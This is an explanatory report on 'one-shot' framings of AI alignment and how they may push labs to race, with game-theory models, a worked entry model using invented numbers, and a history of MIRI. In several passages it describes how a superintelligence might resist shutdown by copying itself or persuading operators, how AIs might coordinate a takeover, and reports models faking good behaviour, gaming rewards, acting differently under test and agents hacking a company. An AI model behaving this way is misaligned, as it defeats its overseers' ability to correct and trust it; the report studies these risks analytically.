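# One-shot framings of alignment and the race to build advanced AI

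## What it means to have only one try, and how that can lead to racing

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers, or humanity at large, intend. In ordinary software, a mismatch between intention and behaviour is a bug that somebody fixes. But some researchers think that once an AI exists that could disempower humanity if it tried, a failure of alignment might leave nobody able to correct it. They call that moment the first critical try. A one-shot framing treats alignment as a problem that people must solve correctly on that try.

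Both people who warn against advanced AI and some of the people who build it have used this framing. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable models, had founders who described such systems as a possible catastrophe and set out to build them anyway. Their fear may have been one reason they did. If humanity gets only one try, it matters enormously who makes it, and a developer who takes the danger seriously may conclude that they should be the one. If so, warnings about AI helped start the race that many of the people who gave them now deplore. Otherwise, the race has more ordinary causes, and changing how people talk about second chances will do little to slow it.

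A race here means competition in which developers move faster, or take less care, because they fear a rival will finish first. Governments also describe AI development as a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how the idea of a contest with China took hold in Washington, where a congressional commission asked in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and President Trump declares that whoever wins AI wins. They see three dangers in such a contest. A rival may win it, it may set off a war, or the winner may lose control of the AI it has built, a danger with no precedent in earlier arms races.

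### Why a superintelligence might escape correction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly, because AI systems can help with the research that produces their successors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many estimates have since shifted to earlier dates.

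Alignment is hard even without malice. Developers train AI partly by reinforcement learning, in which a reward stands in for what the trainer wants, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of a system's goals, because many different goals could produce it and still lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Current systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and some then change their behaviour.

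Switching a superintelligence off, the remedy people usually propose, might not work. A system that has been switched off achieves almost none of its goals, whatever they are, so a superintelligence would have a reason to prevent it. It might also have the means, such as copying itself onto other computers or persuading its operators to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues do not claim that any of this is certain. The worry about having only one try is that testing may miss a fault in a system that can resist repair.

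### Yudkowsky's claim, and a lost spacecraft

The best-known version of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, which at first hoped to build such an AI itself and later asked everyone to stop. In "AGI Ruin", his June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that alignment must succeed on the first critical try at a dangerous level of intelligence, since failure there kills everyone. By "dangerous" he meant, for example, a system able to design molecular machinery and pay somebody to assemble it, or one able to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He granted that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but at the critical try they lose the chance to learn from their worst mistakes. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas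 worked. His bar for success was also low, since he would have accepted an AI that performed one very powerful task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

The list also included a deadline. Yudkowsky argued that people could not simply decide against building AGI, because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. In his view, the way out would be a "pivotal act", an action taken with the help of an early powerful AI that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. Readers easily confuse the deadline with the claim that there is only one try, but the reason to hurry comes from the deadline, since having one try and no deadline would be a reason to take as long as possible.

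On 4 May 2026 Yudkowsky restated the point about the single try on its own, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). The piece argues largely from engineering disasters, and begins with Viking 1, a lander that NASA launched towards Mars in 1975. No technician could reach it there, so its engineers had given it a way to receive new software by radio. It worked on the surface for six years. Then its battery began to degrade, and in November 1982 the engineers sent an update to change how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive another update to undo the damage, and nobody ever regained contact.

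The engineers had foreseen that something would need fixing and had built a sensible mechanism for fixing it. But the mechanism could also break, and when it did, the machine was on another planet, out of their reach. An off switch, a retraining procedure or a second AI set to watch the first would be similar repair mechanisms. They may well help, but they don't make superintelligence a product that a company can recall.

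Yudkowsky separates this point from two others, novelty and ruin. He illustrates novelty with Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 and lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that vapour leaked past a valve, collected in the fuel lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no ground test had reproduced exactly those eleven months. He illustrates ruin with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces got past in 1940 by coming through the Ardennes. France had prepared for over a decade and could have survived losing any number of skirmishes, but it could not lose the campaign and then rebuild the forts in the right place. A new toaster design is novel but not ruinous, because its maker can build another if it fails. Superintelligence, in his view,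 combines all of these problems, and the novelty is worse than NASA's, because every survivable experiment uses an AI that could not have won, which doesn't show whether one that could win would be trustworthy.

### Whether a critical try has to come

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked in 2024 whether there has to be such a moment. He pointed out that a sip from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, since a drinker who was wrong could not learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Having one try is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely. People also get hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, usually by practising on things that are similar enough. Much of the fear must therefore rest on the further claim that AI offers no such practice.

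He then tied the critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of the world against all opposition. AIs could gain this advantage in four ways, and the chances of avoiding each one differ.

- A unilateral advantage means that one AI agent could take over without help from other AIs. (Copies of a model working towards the same ends count as one agent.) Carlsmith thinks people can avoid this and should try to, by keeping power widely spread and defences strong enough that no single agent could win.
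- A coordination advantage belongs to a set of AIs that could take over together and are able to coordinate. This is harder to avoid, since the natural guard against one superintelligent hacker is another superintelligence, and the guards may jointly hold the power that each alone lacks. Relying less on AI for defence would help, as would cutting off the channels through which the agents could conspire.
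- A short-term correlation advantage exists where many AIs, without coordinating, could disempower humanity by all grabbing power within a short period. A war might tempt many of them at once, or one visible revolt might set off others. Carlsmith rates this the hardest to avoid, because blocking communication does not prevent it.
- A long-term correlation advantage is the same thing spread over a longer period. If one agent escapes in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people have had six months to deal with the first, so this situation is easier to avoid than the short-term one.

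None of this establishes how likely the AIs would be to use an advantage once they had it, but it does affect the case for racing. It is natural to think that the first developer to arrive decides everything only in the unilateral case. If AIs from many companies hold the dangerous power collectively, a careful company has aligned only its own. That may still be quite valuable, since a coordinated takeover fails if enough of the AIs it needs refuse to join, but it gives the company much less reason to race.

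### How much earlier failures can teach

An early objection came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thought Yudkowsky often confused the two claims. Christiano pointed out that researchers already had small models of alignment failure to study, and goals in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) that they could not yet meet. He expected training to continue as intelligence gradually rose, without a single leap from weak systems to overwhelming ones, and he expected AI to speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous.

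One of their disagreements is about deception. Yudkowsky had argued that many problems will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, and the obvious candidate is a model that fakes good behaviour to fool its developers. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. But he conceded that a company can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to act on what researchers learn. In his view, the scientific problem is easier than Yudkowsky thinks, but the institutional problem is "vastly harder" than it would otherwise be.

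The argument resumed in the comments on *Irretrievability*. Defenders of the essay said that critics had been replacing "enough" with "anything". If a painter asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent, telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question. Sam Marks, who had complained in 2022 that the framing played down trial and error, argued that each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but that preparation with weaker AIs can lower that chance substantially. This preparation includes studying those AIs, hardening the world's defences and using the AIs to do useful research.

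The defenders seem right about what the 2026 essay claims. If so, the essay leaves open the main question, as Marks and others said, of how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. An incident from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, shows how hard this is to settle. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of it by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR as evidence that AIs knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. An optimist can say that the failure came early and that people studied it within weeks, but a pessimist can answer that they could study it only because those agents were unable to do anything worse.

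People who are optimistic about learning from each AI system also have a reason to build more of them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises racing, but first sets out the argument that alignment researchers need capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down would also slow alignment research. A company that releases successively stronger models to learn from each can make this argument without believing that there is only one try. Being at the front of the field is therefore poor evidence of what a lab believes about second chances.

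### The argument for building first

A safety-motivated developer is one that gives reducing the danger of advanced AI as a main reason for building it. To conclude that it should build because there is only one try, such a developer has to reason roughly as follows.

1. Failure is final. If the first AI able to disempower humanity is misaligned, nobody can repair the mistake.
2. Someone will build such an AI, whatever we do.
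3. Whoever builds it first settles the outcome for everyone.
4. We would be more careful than the likely alternative.
5. Therefore we should build it first.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of experts, described and then disputed the middle step of this argument in an essay for *Time* (2023). She wrote that people fear that if a safer lab pauses, the future may fall to a more reckless one, perhaps in China.

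Premise 1 matters less to the case for racing than its prominence suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for a national race to AGI: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not brings a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and somebody else is racing or probably will. The list does not include the finality of failed alignment. A government that thought alignment trivially easy could accept all four assumptions and race with less worry. In the developer's version, premise 1 makes premise 4 more important, because being the more careful builder matters much more, and may be all that matters, if nobody can clean up after a careless winner.

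Premise 1 also doesn't lead to the conclusion by itself. It covers only how bad failure would be, not whether anyone must make the attempt or whether a careful team would do noticeably better than a careless one. A person who accepts it can just as consistently hold that nobody should build the system, and many do. Yudkowsky ends his 2026 essay with this view, arguing that good engineers know which projects lie far beyond their understanding, and that nobody that wise would attempt superintelligence with anything like present methods. Three weeks earlier, he had published an essay titled "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction". Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, likewise wants humanity to prevent AGI and superintelligence and build other things instead.

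Having only one try can give rivals a reason to hold back rather than race. People often picture a race as a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with simple payoffs. If two rivals both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each then does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. But if a lone racer might lose control of its AI, with no second chance, its payoff must be lower than 4. Once that payoff falls below 3, the best reply to a rival who holds back is to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. They think the assumptions behind racing themselves lead to this dilemma, because an AI able to defeat the armies of great powers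 would also threaten the state that made it if it escaped control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival superpowers, and its results also depend on how harmful losing control would be. Under some conditions, a moratorium serves a state's own interest.

Competitors may fail to act on this even when they see it. In the economic model of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, and they don't need to believe they would be the most responsible builder to do so.

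The remaining premises are claims about the world, and any of them can be false. On premise 2, *Are you really in a race?* recalls two generations of gifted and well-meaning Americans who believed they were in a race for survival with a totalitarian enemy. The first worked to build an atomic bomb, though Nazi Germany had decided against a comparable effort. The second worked to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. A developer can also make premise 2 true by acting on it. *The Hopium Wars* argues that a Western sprint would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners on safety. Premise 3 requires something like Carlsmith's unilateral advantage, and Christiano doubts that a single AI will pull so far ahead of the others. Premise 4 is the hardest for a lab to check about itself, because every lab can believe it and the rival in the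 comparison is partly imaginary.

A founder's remark that AI could be catastrophic is weak evidence of why the founder built it, because many steps separate that belief from the decision to build. Four questions help to assess each lab.

Founders' general alarm about AI doesn't show that they believed there would be only one try, since a person can expect a disaster and also expect warnings and repairs along the way. Their statements about second chances are better evidence. Their other motives matter too, because scientific ambition, money or distrust of a particular rival can lead people to start a company even if they don't accept premise 1. So does what they did once they had the means, including whether they gave up any speed for safety when doing so put them at a disadvantage. The last thing to check is how rivals responded. The argument for building first treats rivals' plans as fixed,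 but if a careful newcomer makes everyone else hurry, it changes the odds it set out to improve.

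## When entering a race makes a good outcome more likely: a worked model

A developer that joins a race to make it safer may finish first in place of a less careful developer, but it also gives everyone already racing another rival to fear. The small model below, which is original to this report and uses invented numbers, compares these two effects.

### What a newcomer adds and what it costs

Suppose one developer is already building an AI that could disempower humanity, and a second is deciding whether to start. Five quantities matter.

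- r is the chance that the AI is aligned at the first attempt if the existing developer finishes first with nobody chasing it.
- q is the same chance if the newcomer finishes first.
- p is the newcomer's chance of finishing first.
- d is the amount by which both r and q fall because the two developers now hurry.
- k is the chance that somebody can repair a failure. If there is only one try, k is zero.

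If the newcomer stays out, things can go well in two ways. Either the AI is aligned at the first attempt (chance r), or it isn't and somebody repairs it (chance k(1 − r)). The total chance of a good outcome is k + (1 − k)r.

If the newcomer enters, it wins with chance p and then succeeds with chance q − d. Otherwise the existing developer wins and succeeds with chance r − d. The chance of success at the first attempt is therefore p(q − d) + (1 − p)(r − d), which simplifies to r + p(q − r) − d. Repair works as before, so this expression takes the place of r in the earlier total. Subtracting one total from the other gives the effect of entry:

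change in the chance of a good outcome = (1 − k)[p(q − r) − d]

The newcomer's advantage in safety, q − r, helps only if the newcomer wins, while the harm d applies whoever wins. So a newcomer with an even chance of winning needs an advantage of more than twice d, and one with a one-in-four chance needs more than four times d.

Suppose r = 0.30, q = 0.50 and p = 0.5, and failure is final. The newcomer is a much safer builder, and this advantage adds 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 to the chance of a good outcome. If the loss of care caused by its arrival subtracts 0.05, the chance still rises from 0.30 to 0.35. If it subtracts 0.10, entry makes no difference. If it subtracts 0.15, the chance falls to 0.25, even though the newcomer is as careful as in the first case.

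### What the belief in a single try changes

Because 1 − k is never negative, k changes the size of the effect but not its sign. With d at 0.05, entry adds 0.05 to the chance of a good outcome if failure is final, but only 0.01 if people could repair four failures in five. With d at 0.15, entry subtracts the same amounts. So the belief that there is only one try raises the stakes of entering, but whether entry helps depends on how safe the newcomer is, how likely it is to win and how much it makes others hurry.

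Higher stakes can still change what people do. Founding a lab takes years and a great deal of money, and someone may decide that improving humanity's chances by 0.01 isn't worth the trouble but improving them by 0.05 is. So the one-shot belief can lead people who think well of their own prospects to start a company. It can just as easily lead people who think everyone's prospects are bad to campaign against building advanced AI at all, which is roughly the position Yudkowsky came to hold.

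The result about the sign depends on k being the same for both developers. Suppose instead that the newcomer is no better at getting alignment right the first time (r and q are both 0.30), but builds systems whose faults are easier to undo, so it can repair half its failures while the existing developer can repair only a fifth. With an even race and d at 0.05, entry raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.44 to about 0.51. If neither developer could repair any failures, entry would lower the chance by 0.05. A developer whose main strength is catching and fixing mistakes therefore has a case for entering only if it rejects the one-try belief.

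The belief may also affect d. People who can learn by failing can make up some of the preparation they skipped, but if they can't learn that way, they have to learn everything beforehand, and each month lost to the race probably does more harm. If d is 0.05 when mistakes are forgivable and 0.15 when they aren't, the newcomer in the first example does good only when they are forgivable.

Racing can also reduce k, since a developer with a rival close behind has less time to stop and fix the problems it finds. In the favourable example, where d is 0.05, if the newcomer's arrival lowers k from 0.5 to 0.4, the chance of a good outcome falls from 0.65 to 0.61, even though the first attempt is more likely to succeed.

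### When every entrant thinks it is the careful one

All this assumes that the newcomer knows its own q, but in practice it has to guess. Suppose three developers enter one after another. Each is convinced that it is 0.20 safer than those already racing, but in fact they are all equally safe. Each entry lowers every developer's q by 0.04, failure is final, and every developer in the race is equally likely to finish first. The chance of a good outcome starts at 0.30.

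| Entrant | Its chance of finishing first | The change it expects to make | True chance of a good outcome afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | +0.06 | 0.26 |
| Second | 1/3 | +0.027 | 0.22 |
| Third | 1/4 | +0.01 | 0.18 |

Each entrant expects to make a good outcome more likely, but together they reduce the original chance of one by two-fifths. A fourth entrant, with a one-in-five chance of winning, would expect to make no difference, so a developer with no motive except improving the outcome might stay out of the race.

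Honest self-assessment doesn't entirely solve this. Suppose all three entrants really are 0.20 safer than the original developer. The first entry raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.30 to 0.36, but the second lowers it to about 0.353 and the third to 0.33. Later entrants sometimes displace an earlier one that was equally careful, which doesn't improve safety, and they still add to the hurry. A lab that enters late has to compare itself with the developers it would displace, including any that entered before it for the same reason.

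*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a closely related problem. Several unselfish people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it if she judges that it would do more good than harm. Their estimates are unbiased but contain random errors. Because one person is enough to take the step, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate. If each person has chance x of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one of N people approves it is 1 − (1 − x)^N. When the true value of the step is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone will wrongly take it about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent.

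One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples closely resembles the case for building first. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction of unprecedented power, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by their account started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

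Entering an AI race differs from the curse in two ways that make things worse. In the model of the curse, the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it, whereas each founder of a safety-minded lab thinks that it does. Founders are therefore making estimates about themselves, and they probably tend to overestimate. The curse also concerns a step that somebody takes once, while each additional lab adds another d.

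A rational agent can correct for this by asking what the step would be worth if she were the most optimistic person in the group. Bostrom and colleagues work out a case in which such steps are good as often as bad, and find that she should act only if her estimate of the step's value exceeds 0.54 when one other person could act, or 1 when three others could. They add that the problem is worse when nobody can undo the step, so the finality of failure is a reason to require a higher estimate before acting alone. They also propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by talking the matter over, adjusting their estimates or deferring to the group.

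*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the principle, points out that even the principle's proponents concede that history doesn't clearly support it. That seems a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, since such a rule stops useful dissenters as well as reckless ones. The objection is less helpful to a prospective founder, who still has to explain why other people with the same fears, the same facts and the means to start a lab didn't start one. The curse also covers people who spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation, such as mutual restraint, which one entrant is enough to end.

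### Why more teams take less care

So far the value of d has been arbitrary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the basic reason to think d is positive, which is that racing involves a willingness to trade some safety for a competitive advantage. Other researchers have tried to work out how large that trade would be.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Teams also have some "enmity" towards each other. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

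Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety a little becomes slightly more likely to win, which is worth more to it the greater its enmity. What it loses is some safety in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, those cases are only one in n, so the cost of cutting a corner shrinks as the field grows, while the benefit doesn't. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, each team's safety level is

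safety = μ / (enmity × n), up to a maximum of 1

where μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Put μ at 2 and enmity at 1. Two teams then take full precautions, but five teams take so few that the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving their enmity brings it down to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about capability raises the chance of disaster. With two teams, the same μ and full enmity, the chance is zero if nobody knows how capable anyone is. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. It is about 42 per cent if everyone knows everything, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks too. Adding teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, since a weak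 and desperate team is then unlikely to win.

Some experimental evidence supports the part about desperation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which people in a race chose between safe and unsafe development, with the maximum private risk set at one of three levels. Falling behind pushed people towards the unsafe choice. However, the risk in the experiment was private, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone.

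The model in *Racing to the Precipice* has a large gap on the question of whether to found a lab, because the number of teams is fixed and nobody decides whether to enter. No team is inherently more careful than the others, either. A developer that cared only about avoiding disaster would have an enmity of zero, and if every team were like that, all of them would take full precautions. Such a developer might cut corners if it believed its rivals' AI would fail, but the model can't represent that belief because it gives all the teams the same attitudes. It can represent distrust of what a particular company or government would do with an AI that worked. That distrust is enmity as the model defines it, and more of it always means more danger.

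*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economic model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reaches a similar result by modelling firms' budgets. Above a critical number of firms, they race for AGI even though it has become a bad bet. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they also let firms spend more on safety and can lower the risk of catastrophe, but above it they raise that risk. These firms race because they want the value of being first, so the model doesn't describe a founder who would happily lose to a safer rival.

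Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how additional labs affect the speed of AI development and the chance of catastrophe. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. It keeps the whole benefit of arriving early, including better odds of winning a commercial prize, but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Gan's illustrative scenario covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With two labs, this takes about 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe on the way is 53 per cent. With three labs, it takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. With four or five, it takes under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance.

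Applying these figures loosely to the entry model gives a d of 0.22 for the third lab. Even a third lab that was certain to get alignment right would add only about 0.18, because it would finish first one time in three and the chance of a good outcome was already 0.47. That is less than d, so on these numbers no third lab could be careful enough to justify entering. For a fourth lab, d is only 0.06, because the others are already going almost as fast as they can, and an advantage of about 0.24 would be enough to justify entry. Joining a race is therefore easiest to justify once the race is already bad.

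These figures are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of commercial competition so that three labs would choose that pace. In his model any lab's AI can cause the catastrophe, whereas in the entry model only the winner's can. But his calculations suggest that d can be large and that it depends heavily on how many labs are already in the race.

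In one variation of his model, which comes closer to describing developers who value safety, every lab counts all of the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it, but still competes for the prize. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 33 per cent. If the labs agreed on a single pace, it would fall to 6 per cent.

### Why a worse disaster may not slow anyone down

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a certain kind of race, the prospect of a terrible failure won't make people hold back. Two rivals can each deploy an AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. If the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same loss.

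Suppose the prize is worth 60, deploying costs 10, and an AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If it is misaligned, it causes a disaster that costs each side 100. Deploying is then worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 on average. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −50, since the rival's disaster hits both sides and the loser gets no prize. A rational player therefore deploys, despite an expected loss of 30. If a disaster costs 1,000 instead, the two figures become −480 and −500, and deploying is still better by 20. The difference stays the same because the expected cost of disaster is equal in both cases.

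Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 20, where deploying starts to beat waiting, to 120, where deploying would be worthwhile in its own right. If the loss from a disaster is raised to 1,000, the lower end stays at 20 and the upper end rises to 1,020. A worse disaster therefore doesn't change the prize at which deploying beats waiting, but it widens the range of prizes for which racing looks irrational from the outside.

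The second premise of the argument for building first is that a rival will deploy if you don't, and the result here depends almost entirely on it. If both sides could wait, each would get zero, which is better than −30. Tan acknowledges that a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts before the race has begun, can lead to the same trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. He replies that his own model begins with the race already under way. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises, two firms also face a common disaster, and a low risk sustains perpetual racing but a high risk rules it out. So people don't always ignore dangers they share with a competitor.

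Tan models safety-minded developers by letting a player believe that its own AI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. The cost of disaster then no longer cancels out, and the player gains an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals the cost of disaster multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of being aligned. Suppose the player puts its own AI's chance at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.3. If a disaster costs 100, the premium is 20, which is more than the 10 it costs to deploy, so the player would go first even if the AI earned nothing. If a disaster costs 40, the premium is 8, and a player with no interest in the prize would stay out.

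This is the clearest published account of how a belief in irreparable failure could tip someone into entering the race. The belief works the same way as the costs of founding a lab did earlier, by multiplying a difference in safety that the builder already believes in. If that difference isn't real, neither is the extra benefit of entering. Tan identifies this with the unilateralist's curse, but the two are not quite the same, since the curse can also affect people who don't think they are better than anyone else.

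He also predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster that people survive, would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules. It might even speed up the builders who think they are safer than their rivals, because they would now expect a worse disaster if a rival won. That conclusion holds only if they still think they are safer after the disaster. A builder whose own system caused it might reasonably conclude that its methods were no better than anyone else's, which would shrink the premium.

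The model leaves out d. Safety improves with time spent on research, but each player compares deploying with waiting at a single moment, when the chance of alignment is already settled, and both players are in the race from the start. The model can therefore explain why a worried developer near the finish would deploy, but not whether that developer should have joined. Tan's proposed remedies apply at the same moment. One requires developers to post a large sum in advance, which they forfeit if they deploy an uncertified AI. The other shares the prize between the players. In the example above, the loser would need to receive about 45 per cent of it for the winner to wait as long as the two would jointly want.

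### Whether a careful newcomer can slow its rivals

Everything so far assumes d is positive. If a newcomer's caution led its rivals to race less hard, d would be negative, and entry could help even if the newcomer were no safer than its rivals.

The Chicago economists think this can happen. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. The economists see a similar benefit in a government-backed project that puts safety before speed. In both cases, rivals must believe that the cautious developer will stay cautious when it has a chance to win.

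Gan is less hopeful. In his model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the commercial prize is large enough relative to what each lab keeps anyway, but speed up if it is smaller. Under his main assumptions, the two tendencies exactly balance. If one lab slows to the pace that would suit everyone, the others slow only part of the way, and the first lab would gain by speeding up again. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that subsidising careful developers doesn't reliably make a race safer when they are only slightly more safety-conscious than their competitors.

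A newcomer's promise to go slowly is also hard to reconcile with its reason for entering. In the entry model, its safety advantage matters only if it has a real chance of finishing first, and a rival that sees such a chance has little reason to slow down.

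## The Singularity Institute: from building first to asking for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first it wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Later it hoped to build a safe superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one, and it now asks governments to stop everyone from building one. Its leaders believed under both of the later policies that there would be only one try at alignment, so that belief alone can't have determined which policy they chose.

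### "Someone" is us

The institute's original mission was to create a self-improving AI that was "Friendly", meaning that its goals were reasonably in harmony with what people want. The founders intended to build this AI themselves. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to do it and that "'Someone' is us." He described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one.

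The mission statement and the video both appear in a timeline of the institute's strategy, which a participant compiled with an AI research tool and posted in the comments on Wei Dai's essay *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Dai is a cryptographer who began arguing against the plan in 2004. AI tools sometimes misquote, but the timeline's main point matches an account from the time by Holden Karnofsky (2012), a critic of the institute, who also described it as trying to develop AI before anyone else could.

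It's harder to say how fast the institute wanted to go. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it had started out trying to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. That account doesn't fit perfectly with the word "Friendly" in the first mission statement, or with a 2001 paper on how a self-improving AI could stay benevolent. But if it is roughly right, the institute was most eager to move fast when it was least worried about the dangers of AI. After it turned to the alignment problem around 2003, its reason to hurry was that somebody else might finish first.

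The institute did very little to compete in the race to build advanced AI. Its 2009 budget was $541,080, and it lost $118,803 to theft that year. Karnofsky thought its core staff seemed more focused on blog posts and on training people to be rational than on AI or the theory of making it Friendly. In 2013 it gave up its annual conference and rationality training to concentrate on mathematical research.

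Its ambition to build also became more conditional that year. Yudkowsky and the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, disagreed about the mission and agreed as a compromise that MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human AI with humane and stable goals. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to build one. Yudkowsky said in a conversation the same year that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". He added that it needn't happen in MIRI's basement, as long as the project doing it was concerned enough about the danger. He had never had much hope of handing research results to a random AI project thirty years later.

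### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why it would not recommend the institute to donors. He thought an AI catastrophe would become more likely if people accepted the institute's arguments.

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built an AI vastly more intelligent than people, that it had a formal argument that the AI was Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on. The proof might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might be wrong. The AI might also have a flawed picture of the world, which would become apparent only after it had changed a great deal. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, he wrote, and the institute's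 plan meant placing "the world's largest bet" on an untested theory.

Karnofsky used the one-shot argument against the people who had made it. If failure is final and nobody can test the theory, that is a strong reason not to switch the machine on. But he thought the need to get everything right without testing came largely from the kind of machine the institute had chosen to build. He distinguished agents, which carry out whatever action they calculate to be best, from tools, which only report the calculation. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and shows the best one, and the driver can ignore it. In his view, a very intelligent tool could do the same for harder questions, and people could use it to run safe experiments before building any agent.

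Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. He replied that a programmer in such a hurry wouldn't use a theory of Friendliness either, because it would slow the project down. He thought the right response to that danger was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. MIRI came to a similar conclusion about ten years later.

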